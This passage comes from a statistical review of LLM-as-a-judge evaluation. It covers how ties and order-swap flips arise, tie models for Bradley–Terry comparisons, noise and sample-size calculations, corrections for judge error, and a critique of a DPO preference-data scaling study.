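The pairs included 500 easy ones, each with a helpful answer and a deliberately bad one, which raised the agreement figures somewhat. The 3,662 pairs where GPT-5's scores tied but the reference scores differed are a more useful test. When GPT-5 compared the answers in these pairs directly, it chose one 97.9% of the time, and 78.5% of its choices were right. Its accuracy was 66% when the reference scores were close and 94% when they were far apart. Most of these ties therefore came from the scoring method, and a report that two models "tie on 60% of prompts" would have greatly exaggerated their similarity.

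But breaking ties does not always add much information. A lower tie rate can come from noise or a preference for longer answers as easily as from better judgment. In a test on 500 prompts, Landesberg had GPT-5 score each answer five times and averaged the scores. The share of prompts with a tie for the highest score fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. He also adjusted the scores of five judges for answer length. This broke many ties, but the adjusted scores agreed with the reference about which answer was better 3.7 percentage points less often on average.

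### Ties from order swaps

A pair also ties under the order-swap rule when the judge picks a different answer in each order. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how many ties this can create between texts of unequal quality. The researchers asked four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) which of two passages was more relevant to a search query. The models had to choose one every time, and the researchers counted a tie when the choice changed with the order. Human assessors had put the two passages in different relevance classes, so ideally no pair would have tied.

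Tie rates ranged from 24% to 45%. Nearly a third of the pairs tied even when one passage had the top grade and the other was irrelevant. A model was right 85% to 93% of the time when it made the same choice in both orders.

Yu and colleagues interpret the flips as the model treating the passages as equally relevant. Their confidence figures make this doubtful. In about three-quarters of the tied pairs, the model gave its choice a probability above 95% in both orders, even though the choices contradicted each other. A model that treated the passages as equally relevant would more likely give lower probabilities in both orders.

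Position bias can explain this pattern. Suppose a judge adds a fixed bonus to whichever answer comes first, then picks the answer with the higher total. Swapping the answers will flip its choice whenever the difference in quality is smaller than the bonus. A flip therefore shows only that the difference is smaller than the bonus, and if the bonus is large, the difference could be too.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) measured how flips depend on the difference between two texts' human ratings. Six judges compared pairs of texts in both orders, drawn from 200 passages that teachers had compared for readability and 200 student essays with human grades. The table gives the share of flips for the readability passages. "Close" pairs are the quarter with the smallest differences in human ratings, and "far" pairs are the quarter with the largest. The last column shows how well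 a ranking built from the judge's verdicts matched the teachers' ranking, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Judge | Flips, all pairs | Flips, close pairs | Flips, far pairs | Correlation with teachers' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 22% | 28% | 10% | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20% | 34% | 4% | 0.83 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 21% | 30% | 8% | 0.76 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 16% | 27% | 3% | 0.79 |
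| Gemma 3 4B | 78% | 91% | 54% | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 24% | 43% | 4% | 0.83 |

Every judge flipped more often on close pairs, and this was also true of the essays. Flips from a single judge therefore help show how similar two texts are, but they are much less useful for comparing results from different judges. Gemma 3 4B flipped more than three times as often as GPT-5.4-nano, always in favour of the first text, yet the two judges' rankings were about equally accurate. Two teams using Gemma and GPT-5.4-nano could report tie rates of 78% and 22%, respectively, for the same texts.

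In their study of web pages, however, Li and colleagues concluded that position bias is an inherent weakness of the models and not just a result of close calls. Among the pairs on which judges gave inconsistent verdicts, human-labelled ties were no more common than wins or losses.

That evidence is weaker than it looks. Only 109 of Li and colleagues' 654 pairs were ties, compared with 269 wins for one side and 276 for the other. If they compared the raw numbers of inconsistent verdicts, ties could have been twice as likely to get one and still have had fewer in total than either wins or losses. The labels are also a poor measure of closeness, because a human "win" can be narrow. Brocai and Becker's finer ratings suit the question better, but they come from school texts and small judges, and may not carry over to chat answers or stronger judges.

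### Easy questions and shared failures

Two answers can also tie because both are good enough or because both fail. If a user asks for the capital of France, a weak model and a strong one will usually both say Paris, so the judge has no reason to prefer either answer.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found evidence of this in human votes from Chatbot Arena. About 30% to 40% of the votes in their three datasets were draws. Rating systems such as Elo treat a draw as a sign that two models are equally strong and move their ratings closer together. Leaving the ratings unchanged after a draw improved predictions of later votes, including draws, by 0.5% to 3% on average, depending on the rating system. Omitting the same number of votes at random had almost no effect. The gains are small, but they suggest that most draws provide little information about which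 model is stronger.

The researchers then had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 queries from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely for the easiest queries and 1.35 times as likely for the most objective ones. They were not significantly more likely for the hardest queries, so the data support the idea that models draw because both succeed better than the idea that they draw because both fail.

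Shared success has an odd consequence for comparisons with a base model. Suppose a judge can only see whether each answer is right or wrong, and ties whenever both are right or both are wrong. If the base is right with probability p and the tuned model with probability q, independently on each prompt, then the tie rate is:

$$t = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

With a base that is right 80% of the time, the verdicts would be as follows:

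| Tuned model is right | Wins | Ties | Losses | Net win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 10% | 50% | 40% | −30 points |
| 80% (no change) | 16% | 68% | 16% | 0 points |
| 90% | 18% | 74% | 8% | +10 points |
| 100% | 20% | 80% | 0% | +20 points |

Here the tie rate rises as the tuned model improves, because more pairs consist of two correct answers. If the base model were right less than half the time, the tie rate would fall instead. The same kind of improvement could therefore raise the tie rate on a benchmark of easy questions and lower it on a benchmark of hard ones.

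Ties between weak answers may also hide larger differences in quality than ties between strong ones. Landesberg looked at prompts where GPT-5 had given two or more answers the same top score, and calculated how much better the result would have been if the reference scores had decided. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gain was 0.052 when GPT-5's mean score for the answers was above 0.9, but 0.124 when it was below 0.7. A single tie category mixes these cases, which is one reason to give judges a separate "both fail" option, as some human studies do.

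### Gaps between models and gaps between texts

Tang and colleagues also checked whether draws were more common between models with similar ratings and found almost no relationship. The chance of a draw was about the same for most rating gaps and only slightly lower for the largest tenth, at 0.89 to 0.96 times the usual level. This seems to conflict with Brocai and Becker, whose judges flipped far more often on close pairs.

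The two studies measured different gaps. Tang and colleagues used the difference between two models' overall ratings, which average over many prompts, while Brocai and Becker used the difference between the two texts that the judge was reading. Equally strong models can write very different answers to the same prompt, and models of unequal strength can write nearly identical ones. (The verdicts also differed in kind, since Arena users declared their draws, whereas Brocai and Becker's judges had to choose and the ties came from flips.)

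A tuned model and its base can therefore be equally strong overall but rarely tie. For example, tuning might make answers to technical questions much better and creative writing worse by the same amount.

### The Davidson and Rao–Kupper models

Statisticians have built ties into the Bradley–Terry model in two standard ways, and both help explain why tie rates respond so weakly to a difference in strength. Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, use the version that Davidson published in 1970. Let a be the strength of the tuned model and b the strength of the base, both positive numbers. In the Davidson model, the probabilities of the three verdicts are:

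$$w = \frac{a}{a+b+\nu\sqrt{ab}}, \qquad l = \frac{b}{a+b+\nu\sqrt{ab}}, \qquad t = \frac{\nu\sqrt{ab}}{a+b+\nu\sqrt{ab}}$$

The number ν (nu) sets how common ties are. If it is zero, there are no ties and the formulas reduce to Bradley–Terry.

Now let d be the natural logarithm of the strength ratio a/b, so that d is zero when the models are equally strong. Dividing the top and bottom of each fraction by √(ab) gives:

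$$t = \frac{\nu}{\nu + 2\cosh(d/2)}, \qquad w - l = \frac{2\sinh(d/2)}{\nu + 2\cosh(d/2)}$$

The function cosh(d/2) is the average of e^(d/2) and e^(−d/2), and sinh(d/2) is half their difference. Near d = 0, cosh is almost flat while sinh rises steadily. For small gaps, the tie rate therefore falls in proportion to the square of d, but the net win rate rises in proportion to d itself. With ν = 2, the model gives these results:

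| Strength ratio a/b | Wins | Ties | Losses | Net win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0 points |
| 2 | 34% | 49% | 17% | 17 points |
| 4 | 44% | 44% | 11% | 33 points |
| 9 | 56% | 38% | 6% | 50 points |
| 16 | 64% | 32% | 4% | 60 points |

A tuned model four times as strong as its base would win four times as often as it lost, but the tie rate would be only about 6 percentage points lower than for two equal models. Someone looking only at ties could easily miss the improvement.

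The MT-Bench example with 62 wins, 66 ties and 32 losses shows the same thing. In the Davidson model, ν equals t/√(wl), which is about 1.48 here. Two equally strong models with that ν would tie on 42.6% of verdicts, or about 68 out of 160. The tuned model tied on 66, even though it won nearly twice as often as it lost.

The weak relationship that Tang and colleagues found between draws and ratings is also compatible with the Davidson model, as long as most of the models were not extremely far apart. If equal models draw 35% of the time, a strength ratio of 3 would lower the draw rate only to about 32%. That is 0.91 times its original level, which is within the range they measured for the largest rating gaps.

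Rao and Kupper proposed the other standard model in 1967. It assumes that the judge perceives the difference d with some random error, and calls a tie if the perceived difference is below a threshold. With a threshold of log κ (kappa), and errors that follow the logistic distribution, the probabilities are:

$$w = \frac{a}{a+\kappa b}, \qquad l = \frac{b}{\kappa a+b}, \qquad t = 1 - w - l$$

When κ is 1 there are no ties, and a larger κ means that the judge must perceive a bigger difference to pick a winner. When κ is 3, two equally strong language models tie half the time. If one is four times as strong as the other, the tie rate falls to 35%. This is a larger drop than in the Davidson model, but the net win rate also rises further, to 49 points. At the same net win rate of 33 points, the tie rate is 43% under Rao–Kupper and 44% under Davidson, so the choice between them matters little here.

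Both models use a single number for everything that affects ties except the difference in strength. That number depends on the judge, its instructions, the scoring method, the prompts and how similar the individual answers are. If tuning changes many answers without making them better or worse on average, d stays at zero and ν falls. Switching to a less cautious judge prompt would have the same effect, so the tie rate alone cannot show which change occurred.

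### Comparing the base model with itself

A self-comparison helps separate the effect of tuning from the effects of the judge and the prompts. The researcher draws two independent answers to each prompt from the base model and gives them to the judge as if they came from different models. Any difference between these answers comes from random sampling, so the tie rate is the one to expect from this judge when the models are the same. The prompts, sampling temperature, judge instructions and rule for order swaps must match those used in the comparison with the tuned model.

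The tie rate between a tuned model and its base is hard to interpret without knowing how often the base ties with itself. Suppose the tuned model and the base tie on 40% of prompts. If the base ties with itself on 42%, the judge could tell the two models apart hardly more often than it could tell the base from itself. If the base ties with itself on 80%, tuning has halved the tie rate, which is much stronger evidence of a change.

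Self-comparison tie rates vary widely between judges. Zheng and colleagues tested position bias on pairs of answers from GPT-3.5. Under the order-swap rule, at least 35% of those pairs would have been ties with GPT-4 as judge, and at least 75% with Claude-v1.

Scoring answers separately can also give a high baseline tie rate. In a small pilot study, Landesberg drew four answers to each of 24 prompts from Llama-3.3-70B and had GPT-4.1-mini score them. The tie rate was 69.4%. In his main study it was 66.5%, even though five out of six pairs compared answers from different models or from the same model with different instructions. The studies used different judges, so the two rates are not directly comparable, but they show why a tie rate of two-thirds does not by itself mean that two models are unusually similar.

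Greedy decoding makes a self-comparison uninformative because the model normally gives the same answer twice. Zhao and colleagues gave identical texts to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash in 1,600 comparisons, and every verdict was a tie. Learning how the judge responds to ordinary variation between answers requires random sampling in both the self-comparison and the comparison with the tuned model.

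Even with this control, an unchanged tie rate does not prove that tuning had no effect. If the judge distinguishes only right from wrong answers and the base model is right half the time, the base model ties with itself on 50% of prompts. It also ties on 50% with a tuned model that is always right. The improvement appears only in the remaining verdicts, which change from 25% wins and 25% losses to 50% wins and no losses.

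## How much of a difference is noise

If researchers repeated a comparison between a tuned model and its base, the win, loss and tie rates would differ somewhat. A new set of prompts might suit the tuned model better or worse. The two models might sample different answers, and the judge might change its verdict on the same pair of answers. A second training run on the same data, with the examples in a different order, would also produce a slightly different tuned model.

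Suppose researchers use N prompts, sample K pairs of answers to each, and have the judge compare each pair M times. The variance of a measured rate (the square of its standard error) is then roughly:

$$V_{\text{run}} + \frac{1}{N}\left(V_{\text{prompt}} + \frac{V_{\text{answer}}}{K} + \frac{V_{\text{judge}}}{KM}\right)$$

Each V is the variance from one source. Adding prompts reduces every term except the one for the training run, while judging the same answers again reduces only the judge's term. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) split the variance on ordinary benchmarks between questions and answers, and the formula extends that split.

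### Standard errors

A standard error shows how much a figure would typically vary between repetitions. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the figure. With one verdict per prompt, the standard errors of the tie rate and the net win rate are:

$$SE(t) = \sqrt{\frac{t(1-t)}{N}}, \qquad SE(w-l) = \sqrt{\frac{w+l-(w-l)^2}{N}}$$

The sampling error of the tie rate follows the usual formula for a proportion. For the net win rate, score each win as 1, each tie as 0 and each loss as −1. The average score is w − l and the average squared score is w + l, so the variance of a single score is w + l − (w − l)².

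These are the results for the earlier example of 62 wins, 66 ties and 32 losses, treating all 160 verdicts as independent:

| Measure | Value | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie rate | 41.25% | 3.9 points | 33.6% to 48.9% |
| Net win rate | 18.75 points | 5.9 points | 7.2 to 30.3 points |

The tie rate is uncertain by about 8 points either way, and the net win rate by about 12. The judge seems to prefer the tuned model, but the data are consistent with either a modest or a large advantage.

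These standard errors include random variation from the prompts, the answers and the judge, because every verdict involves a new draw of all three. They leave out variation between training runs and any consistent error by the judge.

Haldar and colleagues' forced-choice test used 805 prompts, so a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 3.5 points. Of the four training methods they tried on Llama 8B, only the best, with a win rate of 55.3%, differs clearly from an even split.

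### How many verdicts a comparison needs

Detecting a change in the tie rate takes far more data than most judge comparisons provide. Suppose two conditions, such as two tuned models, have true tie rates t₁ and t₂. To have an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need this many independent verdicts in each condition:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[t_1(1-t_1) + t_2(1-t_2)\bigr]}{(t_1 - t_2)^2}$$

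The 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call power. For a fall from 41% to 36%, n is about 1,480, and for a rise to 46%, n is about 1,540, so detecting a 5-point change takes about 1,500 verdicts per condition. That is more than nine times as many as a full MT-Bench run. With MT-Bench's 160 verdicts per condition, researchers can reliably detect only a change of about 15 points, and with AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, about 7 points. Distinguishing a 40% tie rate with the tuned model from a 42% tie rate in a self-comparison would take about 9,500 verdicts per condition.

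Frequent ties also make it harder to tell which model is better. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (Levtsov and Ustalov, 2025) found that Bradley–Terry rankings needed many more comparisons to settle when a large share were ties. In one dataset, 88% of comparisons were ties after the models' scores were rounded to yes or no. The next table shows the effect of ties for a tuned model that wins 60% of the comparisons that are not ties, again with 80% power.

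| Tie rate | Net win rate | Prompts needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 points | about 190 |
| 50% | 10 points | about 380 |
| 88% | 2.4 points | about 1,630 |

Rankings can also put models in order when they don't differ in quality. Levtsov and Ustalov simulated three models that each gave 1,000 random yes-or-no answers, and the Bradley–Terry ranking still favoured one of them. They attribute this to that model being compared more often.

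### Comparing two tuned models on the same prompts

Two tuned models need fewer prompts if researchers compare both with the base on the same set. A factual question that produces a tie for one model will often produce a tie for the other, so this part of the variation cancels out. If ρ is the correlation between the two models' results across prompts, the standard error of the difference is:

$$SE_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2 - 2\rho\,SE_1\,SE_2}$$

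If two models' verdicts on the same prompts have a correlation of 0.5, detecting a fall in the tie rate from 41% to 36% takes about 740 shared prompts, instead of 1,480 separate prompts for each model. Sharing prompts makes no difference if the verdicts are uncorrelated.

Sampling several answers to each prompt can reduce noise further. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on benchmarks with right and wrong answers. When both models had the same questions, random variation in the answers usually caused more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, a difference typically had to reach 11 points to be significant when the models were analyzed separately, 8 points when their results were paired, and 2 to 4 points when Wang also averaged over several answers per question. In one comparison of two models from the same checkpoint, the questions caused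 only about a sixth as much noise as the answers. The same might be true of two tuned versions of one base model, although Wang did not test judges' verdicts.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce variation between answers, although this takes less compute than sampling several answers to each question. In his example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The variance of a single score is 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from the questions and 1/6 from the randomness of the answers. Greedy decoding turns every probability into 0 or 1, which removes the variation between answers but raises the variance from the questions to 1/4, so the total stays the same. Sampling four answers to each question would halve the total variance.

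Wang found a similar pattern on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the noise came from the questions at a temperature of 0.2 and from the answers at 0.8, but the total barely changed. So although greedy decoding made Haldar and colleagues' answers repeatable, it did not necessarily make their win rates more precise.

### Two turns are not two independent verdicts

The 160 verdicts in an MT-Bench run come from only 80 conversations. If the tuned model gets the topic wrong in the first turn, it may lose both of that conversation's verdicts for the same reason.

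Miller's clustered standard error allows for this:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Bigl(\sum_{i} d_{ci}\Bigr)^2}$$

Here d is the difference between a verdict's score and the average score, for verdict i in conversation c. The formula adds up the differences within each conversation before squaring them, so two differences in the same direction count for more than they would separately. With two turns per conversation, a correlation of ρ between them reduces the effective number of verdicts to N / (1 + ρ). For the running example, this gives:

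| Correlation between turns | Effective number of verdicts | Margin for the tie rate | Margin for the net win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 7.6 points | 11.5 points |
| 0.5 | 107 | 9.3 points | 14.1 points |
| 1 | 80 | 10.8 points | 16.3 points |

Even with perfectly correlated turns, the interval for the net win rate stays above zero, but only just.

The correction can be much larger when benchmarks have more questions per group. Miller found that accounting for clustering tripled the standard error on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, and nearly doubled it on MGSM, which translates each maths problem into several languages. The same problem arises when researchers sample five answers to each of 80 prompts and treat the 400 verdicts as independent.

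### Repeating the same judgment

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how often a judge changes its verdict on the same two answers. The test used 29 tasks from ten categories, and each task had one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair 50 times at a temperature of 1, with the answers in random order. A pair's flip rate is the share of trials that did not give its most common verdict.

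| Measure | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mean flip rate | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| Median flip rate | 4% | 6% |
| Highest flip rate | 46% | 56% |
| Tasks with a flip rate above 20% | 8 of 29 | 8 of 29 |
| Tasks with no flips | 8 of 29 | 10 of 29 |
| Mean flip rate at temperature 0 | 2.8% | 7.9% |

A flip rate can exceed 50% because there are three possible verdicts. Most verdicts were stable, and most of the flips came from a minority of tasks. Yagubyan chose pairs of similarly good answers, which scored 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 on average, so flips may be rarer when one answer is clearly better.

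Because the order of the answers was random, these flip rates combine position bias with the judge's randomness. Yagubyan suggests the flips at temperature 0 probably came from small numerical variations in OpenAI's systems. If the order was still random in that test, position bias is at least as plausible. One task had a flip rate of 50% at temperature 0, the rate expected from a judge that always chose the first answer.

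On average, a single trial agreed with the majority of all 50 trials 86.6% of the time. A majority vote needed about 3 trials to reach 90% agreement and 11 to reach 95%. For the 15 least stable tasks, it needed 15 trials to reach 90%.

Yagubyan calculates that about 14 verdicts in a 100-question benchmark would be wrong in this sense. Flips in opposite directions largely cancel out, so the error in the win rate would usually be smaller than 14 points. The study's averages for stable and unstable tasks imply that judge noise would give the net win rate over 100 prompts a standard error of at most about 6.5 points. The standard error from all random sources together would be about 10 points if the models were evenly matched and the judge never called a tie. In that case, repeating every judgment indefinitely would reduce the standard error no more than adding about 75 prompts would.

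Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, also found stable averages despite unstable verdicts. They ran two Qwen judges ten times each on 650 questions, with 15 pairs of answers per question, and measured how often each judge contradicted itself when they swapped the order of the answers. This rate typically varied by less than 0.3 points between runs. However, every run used the same questions, so a different set could still give a different rate.

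Switching to a different judge can change the results more than rerunning the same one. Yagubyan's two judges reached the same majority verdict on only 22 of the 29 tasks. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judges evaluate 141 items from a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and differences in how they treated particular items accounted for another 16.7%.

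*CyclicJudge* (2026) explains why larger prompt sets do not solve this problem. On MT-Bench, the prompts caused more variation in individual scores than any other source, but this variation averages out over the whole benchmark. A judge's generosity does not average out, because it affects all of that judge's scores. Differences in how generously the judges scored overall therefore made up over 94% of the variance in the final benchmark score. In a direct comparison, generosity towards both answers cancels out, but a judge's readiness to call a tie does not.

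Messing attributes less than 0.5% of the variance to prompt wording, but in Yagubyan's study a reworded prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. These results are compatible, since rewording could reverse many close decisions without changing scores much across a varied set of items.

### Variation between training runs

A random seed sets the random choices in a computation. Changing the sampling seed gives each prompt a new, independent answer, and over many prompts these changes average out. Changing the training seed changes the model itself. If one training run happens to produce a model that writes longer answers, the extra length can affect the verdict on every prompt.

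Suppose three tuning runs on the same data have true tie rates of 35%, 41% and 47% against the base. Pooling 160 verdicts from each gives 480 verdicts and an apparent 95% margin of error of 4.4 points. More prompts would reduce this margin, but only by measuring the average of these three models more precisely. A fourth run could easily have a tie rate of 35% or 47%. The standard deviation between the runs is 6 points, so their average has a standard error of 6/√3, or about 3.5 points, no matter how many prompts researchers use. Because three runs are too few to estimate the spread well, the multiplier for a 95% interval rises from 1.96 to 4.3, which makes the margin about 15 points.

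Wang's comparisons of models trained with different seeds show that the variation between them depends on the benchmark. On NQ, pairs of seeds differed significantly more often than chance would predict, while on HellaSwag they did so less often.

Variation between training runs matters when researchers claim that one training method or amount of preference data works better than another. To support that claim, they need several runs of each, with the run as the unit of analysis. This variation doesn't matter for a claim that a particular released model beats its base, so researchers don't need other runs to support it.

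### Correcting for the judge's known errors

More data cannot remove a consistent error by the judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) corrects for such errors with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. For a win rate without ties, the formula uses the judge's sensitivity, which is how often it picks the tuned model's answer when people prefer that answer, and its specificity, which is how often it picks the base model's answer when people prefer that one. Researchers can estimate both rates from pairs that people have also judged.

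$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

If the judge picks the tuned model's answer in 65% of pairs, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.7, the corrected win rate is (0.65 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.7 − 1), or 70%. If people prefer the tuned model's answer in 70 of 100 pairs, the judge picks it in 56 of those 70 and wrongly picks it in 9 of the other 30, which gives the original 65%.

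The same judge would give the tuned model a 55% win rate against an equally good model. It would pick the tuned model in 40 of the 50 pairs where people prefer it and in 15 of the other 50. Haldar and colleagues' best result for Llama 8B is almost the same, so even a statistically significant lead could come from the judge's errors alone.

The correction depends on several assumptions:

- People's preferences are the right standard, and there is an agreed way to settle their disagreements.
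- The judge does better than chance, so that sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1.
- The error rates from the human-labelled pairs also apply to the new comparison. The share of pairs that each model wins may change, but the judge's accuracy on each kind of pair must not.

A researcher who uses a single accuracy figure for both rates also assumes that the judge errs equally on both models' answers. In the example, replacing 0.8 and 0.7 with their average, 0.75, would give a corrected win rate of 80% instead of 70%.

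Correction also makes the result less precise, because the denominator is small and the error rates are estimates. Suppose the 65% comes from 805 prompts and the error rates from 200 human-labelled pairs, 100 won by each model. Lee and colleagues' variance formula then gives the corrected 70% a margin of about 14 points, compared with 3 points for the uncorrected figure. If people had instead judged 200 of the test pairs, the margin would have been about 6 points.

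Lee and colleagues worked out when correcting a judge's verdicts gives a more precise estimate than using the same number of human labels directly. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85, even with unlimited judged prompts. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met this condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval. GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when two models had similar win rates, so many comparisons between a tuned model and its base would probably not meet the condition.

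The correction reduced bias in practice. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to estimate the Chatbot Arena win rates of six models, with a tenth of the human votes for calibration. The corrected estimates were closer to the human win rates for every model. The 95% intervals contained the true value at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

### When the judge errs more on one model's answers

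*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that when a judge marks each model's answers separately, correcting both models' scores with the same error rates can make the comparison worse. In one test, Mistral Large marked biology answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B as right or wrong, and an answer key provided the true accuracy.

| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen | 95% interval |
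|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 points | |
| Judge's marks, uncorrected | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Gemma was slightly better than Qwen, but it scored well below Qwen on the judge's raw marks, and the shared correction more than doubled the apparent gap. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is zero for a judge that guesses, was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. The correction divides by this number, so when it is small, a mismatch in the error rates causes a large error in the corrected result.

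PPI++ starts from a sample of each model's own answers with known labels, then uses the judge's marks on the remaining answers to refine the estimate. It relies less on the judge when the judge is inaccurate. It was the only method here that correctly identified which model was ahead, although it overestimated Gemma's lead.

A shared correction can mislead even when the two models' error rates don't differ significantly. On maths questions, Fiedler found no significant difference in error rates, and the models' true accuracies were only 0.3 points apart, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

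Preference tuning can easily make the judge's error rates differ between the two models, because it may change the tone and length of the answers as well as their quality, so error rates measured on the base model's answers may not apply to the tuned model's. When the judge compares the two models' answers directly, the safest calibration set is a random sample of those pairs, judged by people, with a new sample for each tuned model.

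## What happens as preference data grows

Adding preference pairs usually also increases the number of training steps, and the new pairs may cover other kinds of prompts or contain better answers. Any of these changes could move the tuned model's win and tie rates against the base model.

Bernardelle and Demartini measured how these rates change with the amount of data. They tuned OpenHermes with DPO on growing shares of a pool of preference data, then compared each tuned model with the original OpenHermes on MT-Bench.

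### The pooled-data experiment

The pool combined three open datasets and had 67,248 training pairs. Bernardelle and Demartini drew random subsets of 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of these pairs and tuned models on them, using three random seeds for each subset size, which gave 15 models. They did the same with each dataset separately, which gave another 45.

The table shows the net win rate over OpenHermes, in percentage points. The peak is the best result among the five volumes, and the average covers all five.

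| Training data | Type of prompt | Pairs in full | Peak | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capybara | Conversation | 6,048 | 7.5 | 4.9 |
| Orca pairs | Question answering | 10,320 | 8.5 | 3.9 |
| UltraFeedback | Question answering | 50,880 | 8.3 | 7.6 |
| All three pooled | Both | 67,248 | 19.1 | 15.35 |

The peaks appear to combine all three seeds. The exact figure for the Orca pairs, 8.54, matches 41 net wins in 480 verdicts. A single run of 160 verdicts could only give multiples of 0.625.

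Bernardelle and Demartini conclude that more data generally makes the model better and more stable. But the pooled curve dipped at 60% of the data before recovering, and the shape of the curve varied with the seed. Runs 2 and 3 followed similar paths, with a correlation of 0.94 (P = .006). Run 1 differed from both, mainly at 40%, 60% and 80%, so the average is least reliable around the dip.

The correlation of 0.94 is also weaker evidence than it looks. With five data volumes, its P value would be about .02. The reported .006 fits six points, so the calculation probably included the untuned model at 0%, where every run scores zero by definition.

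Bernardelle and Demartini suggest that the runs differed because each used a different random subset. With 100% of the data, however, all three seeds used the same pairs, so any spread there must come from training or judging. Comparing the spread at 60% with the spread at 100% would help show how much the choice of subset matters.

### The dip at 60% and the extra ties at 100%

The tie rate fell with each increase in data from 20% to 80%, then rose at 100%. Bernardelle and Demartini link the dip in improvement at 60% to the tuned model's answers being "less distinguishable" from the base model's. But the judge picked a winner more often at 60% than at 40%.

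If the tie rate and the net win rate both fall, the loss rate must rise by half of their combined fall. Suppose the results at the two volumes were as follows:

| Share of data | Net win rate | Ties | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 17 points | 42% | 37.5% | 20.5% |
| 60% | 11 points | 40% | 35.5% | 24.5% |

In this invented example, the models differ more at 60%, and all of the extra difference comes from losses. The real dip is in the same direction, whatever its size. If it was not just noise, the 60% models were both easier to distinguish from OpenHermes and worse than the 40% models.

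Bernardelle and Demartini take the extra ties at 100% of the data as a sign that the judge became less confident once the improvement levelled off. They suggest there may be a threshold beyond which more data no longer makes the models easier to tell apart. If ties rise by 4 points while the net win rate stays the same, wins and losses each fall by 2 points. Ties may have increased because the tuned model moved back towards its base, or because more questions ended with two good answers.

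The extra ties could also be chance. Each tie rate comes from 480 verdicts, so the rates at two volumes would have to differ by about 6 points to exceed sampling error. The steady fall over the first four volumes is slightly better evidence of a real trend, since four values in random order would be descending only 1 time in 24. But it is unclear how many ties the judge would have reported without any tuning, because there was no self-comparison.

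### Volume or mixture?

The smallest pooled run used a random 20% of the pool, or about 13,450 pairs. That is more data than the whole Capybara or Orca set, and the mixture is also more varied. UltraFeedback is large enough for a fairer comparison with the pool.

On UltraFeedback, the net win rate averaged 7.6 points across the five data volumes and peaked at 8.325. No volume can have scored below 4.7 points (5 × 7.6 − 4 × 8.325), which is the score one volume would have if the other four all matched the peak. Increasing the data from about 10,000 pairs to 51,000 therefore changed the net win rate by at most 3.6 points. Bernardelle and Demartini describe the model as "steadily refining" its alignment as they added this data, but a change this small could easily be noise.

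By the same reasoning, the three smallest pooled subsets, with 13,450 to 40,349 pairs, must have averaged at least 12.8 points. UltraFeedback averaged 7.6 points, although its largest run used 50,880 pairs, so volume alone cannot explain the pool's advantage.

The next table compares these differences with rough 95% margins of error, calculated assuming a 40% tie rate and independent verdicts.

| Comparison | Difference | Margin of error |
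|---|---|---|
| Pool at its peak, against the base | 19.1 points | 7 points |
| Each single dataset at its peak, against the base | 7.5 to 8.5 points | 7 points |
| Pool average, against UltraFeedback average | 7.75 points | 4 points |
| Capybara average, against Orca average | 1.0 point | 4 points |
| Largest possible change between UltraFeedback volumes | 3.6 points | 10 points |

The pooled models' lead over the base is clear, and their lead over the UltraFeedback models is probably real. The single-dataset peaks are less certain because each is the best of five results and so is likely to be too high. All the runs also used the same 80 MT-Bench questions, so the true margins of error are probably wider.

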